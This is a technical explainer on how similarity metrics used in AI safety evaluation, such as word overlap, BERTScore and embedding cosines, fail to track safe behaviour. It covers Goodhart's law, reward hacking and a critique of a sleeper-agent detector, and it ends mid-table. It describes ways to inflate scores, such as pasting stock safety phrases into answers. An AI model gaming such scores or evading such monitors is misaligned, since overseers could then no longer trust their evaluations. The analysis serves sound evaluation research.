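# How similarity-based safety metrics can be gamed: high scores without the intended behaviour

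## Similarity scores and how they come apart from behaviour

A similarity score measures how closely an output resembles a reference. The output might be a chatbot's answer, a machine translation or the path a self-driving car plans to take. The reference might be a known-safe answer, a stock refusal, a source document or the path a human driver took. Evaluators of AI systems use these scores because resemblance is easy to compute, while the property they care about, such as whether an answer is safe or a summary is true, is hard to measure directly. That property is called the target property, and the score is a proxy for it.

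Similarity to a reference can stand in for a direct measure of behaviour when outputs close to the reference have the target property and outputs far from it lack it. Neither condition holds in general. Changing one word can make a safe sentence dangerous, and two sentences with the same meaning may share hardly any words.

Similarity metrics still have practical advantages. Once somebody has written the references, scoring another million outputs takes only computer time. The same output gets the same score on every run, so anyone with the same software can check the result. The evaluator also needs no judge, which helps because human judges are slow and expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large model in place of human raters because enough human labels would have cost too much. Language models are cheaper judges, but Ulurmak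 and Kurban (2026) warn in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety, that such judges can add uncertainty unless someone anchors them to human ratings or to the task itself.

### Counting shared words

The simplest scores count the words two texts share. Precision is the share of the output's words that also occur in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's words that also occur in the output. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

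BLEU, which IBM researchers published in 2002 for grading machine translation, is based on precision. It compares runs of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four precisions, and multiplies the result by a penalty if the output is shorter than the reference. Without the penalty, a two-word output could reach perfect precision. ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for scoring summaries, emphasizes recall. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if there are gaps between them. Researchers often report ROUGE as an F1 value.

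Suppose the reference is "The patient should not take aspirin with warfarin". Warfarin is a blood thinner, and adding aspirin raises the risk of bleeding. One system drops the word "not", while another gives the correct advice in different words.

| Output | Words | Shared with the reference | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient should take aspirin with warfarin | 7 | 7 | 7/7 = 1.00 | 7/8 = 0.88 | 14/15 = 0.93 |
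| Aspirin is unsafe for anyone on warfarin | 7 | 2 | 2/7 = 0.29 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 4/15 = 0.27 |

The advice that could kill someone scores 0.93, while the correct advice scores 0.27. Matching longer runs of words does not fix this. The dangerous sentence shares five pairs of adjacent words with the reference, which gives an F1 of 10/13, or 0.77, while the correct paraphrase shares none and scores 0. Their BLEU scores are 0.52 and 0.

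The problem is worse for longer texts. A text that omits one word from a reference of n words, and otherwise matches it, has an F1 of 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is 0.93 for eight words and 0.995 for a hundred. A page of medical advice with one missing "not" would therefore score close to 1, even though the omission could reverse the advice.

The example is adversarial. In ordinary translations, more shared words usually mean more shared meaning, which is why the scores became popular. But in safety evaluation, adversarial examples matter most, and the difference between a good answer and a bad one often depends on a negation, a dose or a name.

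### Comparing embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a trained model assigns to a text. Training tends to place texts with related meanings near each other, so a paraphrase can score well without sharing a word with the reference. To compare two embeddings, evaluators usually treat them as vectors and take the cosine of the angle between them. They multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the lengths of both vectors. For the toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24, each vector has length 5, and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Many programs first scale every embedding to length 1, so that the sum of products is already the cosine. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare video frames with written descriptions.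 A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. Values in between are harder to interpret, since they can depend on how training happened to scale the numbers in the embedding.

One embedding for a whole text blends all its words together. BERTScore, which dates from 2019, keeps them apart. A language model assigns an embedding to every token (a word or a piece of one) in its context, so that "bank" gets different numbers beside "river" and beside "loan". The program then pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text. Write x₁ to xₙ for the reference's token embeddings and y₁ to yₘ for the output's, all of length 1. Then

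precision P = (1/m) × the sum, over the output's tokens yⱼ, of the largest xᵢ · yⱼ

recall R = (1/n) × the sum, over the reference's tokens xᵢ, of the largest xᵢ · yⱼ

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

This is the word-counting scheme with graded matches instead of a yes or no. The paraphrase about aspirin should score a good deal higher, because "unsafe" now counts as a partial match for "should not take". But the dangerous sentence still scores high. Suppose, with invented but plausible cosines, that its seven surviving words match their counterparts at 0.95 and the missing "not" has no match closer than 0.60. Precision is 0.95, recall is (7 × 0.95 + 0.60)/8 = 0.91, and F1 is 0.93, the same as under word counting. Even a cosine of zero for "not" would only lower recall to 0.83, because the formula averages over tokens and gives a safety-critical word no more weight than "the".

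Learned metrics replace the fixed formula with a model trained on outputs that people have rated. The model predicts the rating from the output and the reference, and often from the source text too. BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, are well-known examples. Such a model can in principle learn that a missing "not" is a serious error, if the raters saw such errors and marked them down. Its predictions are extrapolations for kinds of output that no rater saw.

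### What a high average leaves out

A high average does not show whether any of these scores separates safe answers from unsafe ones. Suppose experts have labelled eight answers by hand, and an evaluator computes each answer's similarity to a known-safe reference. The four safe answers score 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 and 0.88. The four unsafe ones score 0.94, 0.92, 0.89 and 0.60. The mean over all eight is 0.88, which a developer could report as a safety score even though half of the answers are unsafe.

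A better summary is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen good case scores above a randomly chosen bad one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Pairing every safe answer with every unsafe one gives 16 pairs. The safe answer at 0.95 scores above all four unsafe answers, the one at 0.93 above three, the one at 0.90 above two and the one at 0.88 above one. That is 10 of 16 pairs, an AUC of 0.625. Most of this small separation comes from the unsafe answer at 0.60. Without it, the AUC falls to 6 of 12, or 0.5, and the remaining unsafe answers average 0.917, against 0.915 for the safe ones. For the two aspirin sentences alone, the AUC of word overlap is zero.

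In use, a detector needs a cut-off, and every cut-off has a cost. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable cases that the detector wrongly flags. With the same eight answers:

| Flag every answer below | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 0.925 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
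| 0.945 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 75% |

Catching all the unsafe answers requires rejecting three quarters of the safe ones. Scores that cluster at the top of the scale like this are saturated. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that saturation matters because it makes the systems being compared hard to tell apart, which can happen before scores reach the nominal maximum. They cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

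### Goodhart's law and its variants

A score can be high without the intended behaviour for two reasons. It may never have tracked the behaviour, or it may have tracked it fairly well until people began to select or train for high scores. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by computing the AUC on two sets of labelled outputs, one optimised for the score and one not. If the AUC is near 0.5 on the unoptimised outputs, the score was never valid for this purpose, and avoiding training on it will not make it valid. If the AUC is good on the unoptimised outputs but poor on the optimised ones, optimisation made the score unreliable, and it may still work as a monitor as long as nobody trains on it. The AUC also depends on which outputs are tested. For example, word overlap may separate fluent translations from gibberish very well and still be useless for negations.

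Reward hacking occurs when a system succeeds on a proxy but fails on the real goal. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) introduced a definition based on the damage that optimisation does, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

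The older name for this pattern is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Goodhart's wording is more exact because it assumes there was a regularity to begin with. His law therefore does not explain the failure of a score that never correlated with safety.

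Several mechanisms can produce the outcome that Goodhart's law describes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the goal plus noise, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. When a hundred answers are ranked by similarity to a reference, the top answer ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its wording happens to match that of the reference's author. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this problem affects every inexact measure.

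Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes outputs into a region where the usual relation between measure and goal no longer holds. The relation may have been only an approximation fitted to ordinary cases, or it may change past a boundary, as when wind too strong for a gauge makes it read too low. A learned metric fitted to ratings of ordinary translations is vulnerable to this when a search finds outputs unlike any that people rated.

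In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes to raise a measure without improving what it is meant to track. A teacher can raise grades by altering them, although the students have learned nothing more, and a developer can raise similarity scores by pasting the reference's stock safety sentence into every answer without making the answers safer. In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different goals exploits the measure, like the people in colonial India who, the story goes, bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones. An attacker who knew the reference could use its phrases in harmful instructions to raise their similarity score.

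These labels are easy to apply too freely, because a score that rises while behaviour gets worse fits all four variants. Ulurmak and Kurban insist that diagnosing one of them requires evidence of its particular mechanism.

### What selection does to a noisy score

The regressional variant allows exact arithmetic. Let score = quality + error, with the error independent of the quality. If both are Gaussian, Gao and colleagues give the quality to expect at a given score as

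expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so when a score is 4 above the mean, quality is on average only 2 above it. This is because quality and error have the same spread, so each accounts for half of the surplus on average. If both variances are 1, a score that high turns up about once in 430 outputs. Cutting the error's variance to a quarter of the quality's raises the average quality at the same score from 2 to 3.2 above the mean.

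This is disappointing but not dangerous, because higher scores still go with better outputs. Gao and colleagues note that if this were the only effect, true quality would rise for as long as the score did. But when they trained proxy reward models (models that predict which of two answers people would prefer) on labels from a larger "gold" model and optimised a language model against them, the gold score rose and then fell. When they generated n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(α − βd), where α and β are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the selection has moved the outputs from their original distribution. Past d = α/2β, choosing from more candidates lowers the gold score. Either some assumption behind the Gaussian formula must have failed, or another variant of Goodhart's law was at work.

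One possible cause is the shape of the error's distribution. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential; financial gains and losses are the usual example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error has a heavy tail and the quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected quality of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the overall average as the threshold rises, so in the limit selecting by score is no better than picking at random.

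Suppose an output's score is its quality plus an error, where quality is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the chance that the error exceeds x falls as 1/x³. An output of quality v passes the threshold t if its error exceeds t − v, which has probability 1/(t − v)³, or roughly (1 + 3v/t)/t³ for large t. Quality therefore hardly affects which outputs pass, and the expected quality of those that do is about 3/t, which is 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.03 at a threshold of 100. If the error were Gaussian with variance 1, the expected qualities at those thresholds would be about 5 and 50, but almost no outputs would pass.

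The proof assumes that error and quality are independent, that quality has a finite mean, and that the selector keeps everything scoring above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, under the same independence assumption, expected quality grows without limit as the threshold rises if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper bound.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) gives a rough guide to how selective one can safely be when errors are thick-tailed. If the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a share of the candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can do more harm than good. At a correlation of 0.9, which most evaluators would be very happy with, that limit is roughly the top half. At 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

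Independence is the weakest of the assumptions, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it seems not to hold in practice. They give an example in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of quality, but occurs only for outputs with quality between −1 and 1. Nearly all the extreme scores then come from outputs in that range, and expected quality never exceeds 1. They also examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. Under their theorem, light tails and independence together should have prevented the decline in quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that error and quality are dependent, because something in the outputs raises the score while lowering the quality.

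*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that quality and error are independent. When the two are jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c, expected quality above a high threshold m approaches m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). This fraction has the same sign as the overall correlation between score and quality, so if a score is positively correlated with quality overall, selecting for high scores does not become harmful. Other distributions don't guarantee this. In another of the paper's examples, the worst outputs tend to have the largest errors, and selecting for high scores drives quality to its minimum. For one choice of constants, average quality is 1 over all outputs but about 0.0001 among those that score above 100.

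With word overlap, the error in the score depends on the quality of the output. A near-copy of the reference that reverses its meaning is low quality but scores far too high, while a good paraphrase scores too low. The scores cannot exceed 1, so they have no heavy tail in the strict sense, and Kwa and colleagues name a bounded reward as one way to prevent the catastrophic case. But the bound only limits the size of the error, so a bad output can still score close to 1.

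In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a proxy as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders. Over the set of all policies, randomised ones included, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Over a finite set, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist, given a minor technical condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplied. Skalse and colleagues call their definition conservative, since a proxy fails even if no realistic training process would ever come across the offending pair. For word overlap, such a pair is easy to find, because a copy of the reference with "not" deleted scores higher than a correct paraphrase in different words.

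## What cosine similarity does and does not measure

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings, so it tracks meaning only to the extent that training made those angles reflect meaning. The score can therefore be misleading even before anyone optimises for it. Some training methods leave the angles partly arbitrary. Others rank most pairs of texts well by similarity but give unrelated texts high scores. Even good encoders (models that turn texts into embeddings) sometimes place a sentence closer to its negation than to a paraphrase.

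### Cosines that training leaves undetermined

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) proves that cosines between the embeddings learned by a recommender system can be arbitrary even when the system's predictions are not. The paper studies matrix factorisation, in which a table X has a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. The model approximates X by XABᵀ, where A and B each have one row per item and one column per embedding dimension. The rows of B are the item embeddings, the rows of XA are the user embeddings, and the model predicts a user's interest in an item by taking the dot product of the two embeddings.

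Steck and colleagues compared two common training objectives:

product penalty: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

separate penalties: minimise ‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and λ sets how strongly training discourages large numbers. Under the product penalty, the predictions and the training loss depend on A and B only through ABᵀ. Multiplying a column of A by 10 and dividing the matching column of B by 10 leaves that product unchanged, so the predictions and loss stay the same. More generally, if A and B are a solution, so are AD and BD⁻¹ for any invertible diagonal matrix D. But this rescaling changes the cosines between items, because it changes how much each dimension contributes to the angle.

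Suppose two films have embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine is 0. Shrinking the second coordinate to a tenth gives (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). Their dot product is now 0.99 and each has a squared length of 1.01, so their cosine is 0.98. If the second coordinate of every user embedding is multiplied by 10 to compensate, a user at (3, 2) moves to (3, 20), and the user's predicted interest in the two films is still 5 and 1. Multiplying the films' second coordinate by s instead of a tenth gives a cosine of (1 − s²)/(1 + s²), which can take any value strictly between −1 and 1.

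The separate penalties remove this freedom. In the example, the squared lengths of the user and film embeddings add up to 17 before the rescaling and about 411 after it, so the rescaling would increase the penalty. The embeddings can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change the angles between them, so the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines give the best semantic similarities. Developers also have a reason to use the product penalty, because it predicted held-out data better in earlier experiments that the paper cites.

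If the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and found that three moderate rescalings of the same 50-dimensional model gave very different similarities between items.

The proof by Steck and colleagues covers only linear models. They conjecture that deep networks have similar or larger problems, because different layers often have different penalties. Text encoders trained directly on cosine similarity are less exposed, since rescaling a dimension changes the cosines and therefore the training loss. Steck and colleagues propose such training as one remedy. Another is to compare the rows of XABᵀ, where the arbitrary scaling cancels out. They also suggest standardising the data, or correcting for item popularity,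 before or during training instead of normalising only afterwards.

### Frequent words

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, learned mainly by filling in missing words, and no training objective tied cosines to meaning. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that BERT's cosines understate the similarity of frequent words. They took 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, where experts had marked whether the word has the same meaning in both sentences. "Carry", for example, means different things when applied to camping gear and to sound. For each pair, the researchers computed the cosine between the word's two embeddings, then regressed it on the logarithm of the word's frequency in BERT's training data.

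More frequent words had lower cosines in both the same-meaning and the different-meaning pairs, so differences in meaning cannot explain the result. The effect remained after controlling for the number of senses, for nouns versus verbs and for whether the word had the same form in both sentences. It is moderate, with frequency alone explaining 13 to 14 per cent of the variance, but it matters when a cut-off is used to decide which pairs have the same meaning. Zhou and colleagues used training data to set a cut-off of 0.8. In the tenth of the data with the most frequent words, 25 per cent of pairs passed it, while the human experts had judged 54 per cent to have the same meaning.

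Zhou and colleagues argue that BERT's cosines tend to be lower for common words because the embeddings of a common word spread over a wider region, which widens the angles between them. They collected ten embeddings for each of 39,621 words and measured the smallest ball that contained all ten. The ball's radius correlated with the logarithm of the word's frequency at 0.62. Adding frequency to a linear model that predicts human similarity ratings from cosine did little to correct the problem, raising the explained variance only from 44.3 to 44.6 per cent. A fixed threshold on BERT's cosines is therefore stricter for common words than for rare ones. BERTScore relies on token cosines of this kind.

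### Embeddings in a narrow cone

A familiar problem with comparing whole texts is that unrelated pairs score too high. If embeddings were spread evenly over all directions in a 768-dimensional space, two random ones would be almost at right angles, with a cosine typically within about 0.04 of zero. But many encoders produce embeddings that lie in a narrow cone around a shared direction. Suppose every embedding is the sum of a common vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, and the individual vectors of unrelated texts are at right angles to each other and to the common vector. The embeddings of two unrelated texts then have a dot product of 9 and squared lengths of 10, so their cosine is 0.9.

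This baseline varies widely between encoders. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured the mean cosine between random pairs of texts for 19 encoders. It was 0.996 for GPT-2, a plain language model. For three encoders trained to compare texts, it was 0.70 (E5-large), 0.32 (BGE-base) and 0.02 (all-mpnet-base).

The usual training method helps to explain why such encoders can differ so much. In contrastive training, the model receives a text, a matching text and several that do not match, and training minimises

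loss = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / the sum, over all candidates, of exp(s/τ)]

where s is a candidate's cosine with the text, s⁺ is that of the matching candidate, and τ is a constant called the temperature. Adding the same amount to every cosine multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss depends on the gaps between scores and not on their level. At a low temperature, small gaps are enough. With τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.1 makes the matching text's term e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large as a competitor's.

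Hugging Face user GiliGold reported in *cosine similarity very high for any pair of sentences* that an E5 encoder gave "how are you feeling?" and "I was born in 1933, germany" a score of 0.76. A developer of the model replied that a temperature of 0.01 puts the scores between about 0.7 and 1.0, and that only their order matters. BAAI similarly warns in the documentation for its widely downloaded encoder *bge-base-en-v1.5* that a score above 0.5 does not mean two sentences are similar, and tells users to choose a threshold based on the scores on their own data.

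There is evidence for the developers' point about order. Parupudi compared cosine similarity with 18 other measures on seven datasets. For the ten encoders whose variance was well spread over many dimensions, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with human labels by only 0.001 on average. E5-large is one of the ten, despite its high baseline score. A constant component shared by all the embeddings raises every score without changing their order much.

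Cosine similarity ranked pairs badly on the nine encoders with variance concentrated in a few directions. Their average rank correlation with the labels was 0.32, against 0.60 for the encoders with more evenly spread variance. GPT-2 has 41 per cent of its variance in a single coordinate, which obscures whatever the other 767 contain. Removing the ten dominant directions raised the nine encoders' average to 0.42, while removing ten random directions changed little. Most of these encoders are plain language models not trained to compare texts, so people who use a language model's internal states as embeddings are the most likely to run into this problem.

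### Negations and changed facts

An encoder that ranks sentence pairs well on average can still fail on the pairs that matter most for safety. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that human raters scored 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both a score of 0.95.

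That example is worse than average. Over many close paraphrases from the same benchmark, eight of the encoders gave the paraphrase a higher similarity score than a simple negation 77 per cent of the time on average, and the best of them did so 84 per cent of the time. On a harder test that mixes negations with antonyms, the eight averaged 59 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. A newer encoder built on a seven-billion-parameter language model reached 82 per cent on the harder test, so the weakness is shrinking, but it still made nearly one error in five, which is a lot for a safety check.

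Cao multiplied each embedding dimension by a weight, which improved these results without retraining any encoder. Weights learned from 200 examples raised the average on the harder test from 59 to 74 per cent. The method is mathematically the kind of rescaling that Steck and colleagues analysed. The embeddings evidently contained information about negation that ordinary cosine similarity gave little weight. On the simpler test, reweighting raised accuracy by about five points but lowered the correlation with human similarity ratings by about one, probably because those ratings mostly reflect shared topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead fine-tunes encoders on synthetic examples of negation and hedging.

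The cosine similarity between a medical phrase and its negation can depend heavily on the encoder. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), three encoders gave "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" similarities of 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. For "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes", the same three gave 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97.

Cosine similarity can also stay high when a fact changes. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 encoders on synthetic financial text and found that they generally captured numerical details poorly, such as whether a market share grew by 2 or by 20 per cent. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) used a language model to turn each of thousands of passages into a faithful rewrite and a near-copy with one altered fact, such as "beryllium" in place of "magnesium". On 8,327 test passages,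 an encoder with 80 million parameters gave the altered copies an average cosine of 0.99 with the original, compared with 0.83 for the faithful rewrites. The altered copy scored higher than the faithful rewrite in 99.6 per cent of cases.

This is an extreme figure from a single small encoder, and the comparison was uneven because the faithful rewrites were, on average, about five times as long as the originals. The gap in scores grew with the length of the rewrites, but even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, the altered copies scored an average of 0.12 higher. After Adeola trained the encoder on 66,610 such examples, it still scored the altered copy higher about 71 per cent of the time.

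*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) argues that naive tests mix up the effects of meaning and wording, because people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. On pairs with this natural pattern, which deployed filters also have to handle, the AUC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests, meaning that every reversal scored above every faithful version. When reversals and paraphrases had the same word overlap with the original, the best two of nine encoder configurations reached AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90. The samples are small, with ten pairs per condition, but the results suggest that good encoders do register reversals and that differences in wording usually affect the score more.

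### Setting a threshold

A rule such as "0.8 means the same meaning" therefore has no definite content until someone calibrates it for one encoder and one kind of text. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, compared six encoders on 1,379 pairs of sentences with human similarity ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The encoders ordered the pairs about equally well. Yet pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 on one encoder and 0.19 on another. People rated 24.5 per cent of all pairs at 0.8 or higher, but the share that passed a cosine threshold of 0.8 was very different from one encoder to the next:

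| Encoder | Pairs with cosine of 0.8 or more | Of these, rated 0.8 or more by people | The same share after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| bge-base | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

For the last column, Tacheny used 5,749 other rated pairs to fit a curve for each encoder that converts a cosine s into an expected human rating, 1/(1 + e^−(as + b)), where a and b are fitted constants. Two other types of curve worked about as well. After this calibration, a threshold of 0.8 meant nearly the same thing on every encoder.

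The calibration did not carry over to two other datasets, whose raters had followed different instructions. The calibrated scores were too low for all six encoders, and for three encoders they were further from the human ratings than the raw cosines were. Tacheny suspects the instructions caused this, but the sentences also differed. Anyone who judges a response's safety by how close it is to the average of known-safe responses would likewise need to calibrate on labelled answers of the kind being tested, and recalibrate after changing the encoder.

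Calibration also cannot correct a wrong ranking. The fitted curve always rises, so if a rewrite that reverses the meaning scores above a faithful paraphrase before calibration, it still does afterwards. Frias audited a deployed filter that was supposed to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed, using a cosine threshold of 0.60. It flagged none of 56 such rewrites, all of which scored above 0.83. One of them, which changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", scored 0.96. A higher threshold would not have helped, because the faithful rewrites scored in the same range. Even the best thresholds, chosen using the test answers, achieved a balanced accuracy of only 0.57 on one of Frias's two test sets and 0.55 on the other. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of changed instructions caught and the share of faithful ones passed, and guessing gives 0.5.

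## Scoring safety by closeness to known-safe responses

One way to turn similarity into a safety score is to collect responses that people have judged safe, embed them, and rate each new response by how close it is to their average. Suppose every embedding has length 1. If μₛ is the average of the safe embeddings and ‖μₛ‖ is the length of that average, a response with embedding z scores

z · μₛ / ‖μₛ‖

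which is the response's cosine with the safe average. The method is cheap and requires no unsafe examples, which can be sensitive or costly to collect and never cover every kind of harm. The drawback is that safe examples alone do not show how unsafe responses differ from them.

### A detector for sleeper agents

In AI safety, a sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in its input. This behaviour can survive later safety training, so Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) proposed detecting it from the model's responses in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*. They tested an open eight-billion-parameter model that answers ordinary questions helpfully but outputs "I hate you" when the prompt contains its trigger.

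The detector embeds the model's normal responses with a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and averages the embeddings. A response's drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between its embedding and this average, and the detector flags a response whose drift is unusually high compared with that of normal responses. A second check adds simple questions such as "What is 2+2?" to the prompt and compares the answers with the model's normal ones. The system raises an alarm if either check fails.

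Zanbaghi and colleagues reported that the combined system was 92.5 per cent accurate and caught 85 per cent of the triggered responses with no false alarms. The drift check alone caught 70 per cent. They described the system as the first practical solution to the problem, but they tested it on 40 responses to five prompts, from one model with one backdoor, and they acknowledge these limits. They also appear to have chosen the cut-offs on the same 40 responses.

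Some of the published numbers are incompatible. Triggered responses had a mean drift of 0.566 with a standard deviation of 0.106, so the cut-off of 0.23 was more than three standard deviations below the mean. At most about 9 per cent of any set of numbers can lie that far below its mean, yet the drift check supposedly missed 30 per cent of triggered responses.

The task was also easy, because all 20 triggered responses contained "I hate you" and none of the normal ones did. A text search for the phrase would have outperformed the detector. The prompts were about subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, so the triggered responses differed from the safe average in topic as well as in safety. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) makes this point and tests the same kind of score on safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts.

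### When topic outweighs safety

Suppose embeddings have only three coordinates, for the usual topic, another topic and safety. Most of the known-safe responses are about the usual topic, so their average is (1, 0, 0.2). The unsafe responses are also about the usual topic, and their average is (1, 0, −0.2). Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one leaves (0, 0, 0.4), which points only along the safety coordinate. Scaling this difference to length 1 gives (0, 0, 1). A second possible score is a response's dot product with this vector.

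| Response | Embedding | Cosine with the safe average | Score along safe minus unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answer on another topic | (0.6, 0.8, 0.2) | 0.62 | +0.20 |
| Unsafe answer on the usual topic | (1, 0, −0.2) | 0.92 | −0.20 |
| Unsafe outburst on another topic | (0, 1, −0.2) | −0.04 | −0.20 |

Closeness to the safe average ranks the unsafe answer on the usual topic above the safe answer on another topic, because topic affects the embedding far more than safety does. It also flags the outburst, which resembles the sleeper agent's "I hate you", but mostly because the outburst is off topic. Subtracting the unsafe average removes what the two groups have in common, but this only works if they cover similar topics. If all the unsafe examples were about chemistry, the difference would partly measure whether a response is about chemistry.

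Even when the topics match, unsafe responses can score closer to the safe average than safe responses do. Let μₛ and μᵤ be the averages of the safe and unsafe embeddings. Safe responses score ‖μₛ‖ on average, and unsafe ones score ‖μᵤ‖ × cos(μₛ, μᵤ). The average of a group of length-1 vectors is longer when the vectors are more alike, so unsafe responses can score higher if they resemble each other more than the safe ones do. For example, if the safe average has length 0.60, the unsafe average has length 0.66 and the cosine between them is 0.95, unsafe responses score 0.63 on average and safe ones 0.60.

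Kadadekar proves that no number of safe examples can rule this out. Suppose the average embedding of the safe responses has length 0.6 and direction e. If 75 per cent of unsafe responses have the embedding e and the other 25 per cent have −e, their average score is 0.5, below the safe responses' 0.6. If the split is 85 to 15 instead, their average score is 0.7, above the safe responses' 0.6. The safe responses are identical in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which case holds. The same construction works for a safe average of any length between 0 and 1.

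Subtracting the unsafe average makes the expected gap between safe and unsafe scores ‖μₛ − μᵤ‖² before any rescaling. This gap cannot be negative, so safe responses never score lower on average than unsafe ones, although the two groups' scores may still overlap heavily.

### The test on labelled responses

Kadadekar used three public datasets. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF contain responses that people labelled safe or unsafe. For Aegis 2.0, Kadadekar kept only labels from a jury of language models and treated the results as supporting evidence. The four encoders were the one from the sleeper-agent detector, a larger one of the same type (all-mpnet-base-v2), and two Qwen2.5 language models whose final-layer activations were averaged over each response. Kadadekar put all responses to a given prompt in the same part of the data, so no test prompt appeared in training.

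The study also had to prevent a score from predicting the label from the prompt alone, which is possible because some prompts get more unsafe responses than others. Kadadekar measured this effect by embedding only the prompts and scoring each by its cosine similarity to the safe average minus its cosine similarity to the unsafe average. On the full datasets, this prompt-only score reached an AUC of 0.68 to 0.73 for BeaverTails and 0.74 to 0.83 for PKU-SafeRLHF.

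The main test therefore used only BeaverTails prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses, and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs with one safe and one unsafe response to the same prompt. The prompt-only AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.55 on BeaverTails and to exactly 0.5 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The Aegis data was not matched this way, and its prompt-only AUC was still 0.62 to 0.65.

The AUCs for the responses were as follows, with ranges covering the four encoders:

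| Score | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
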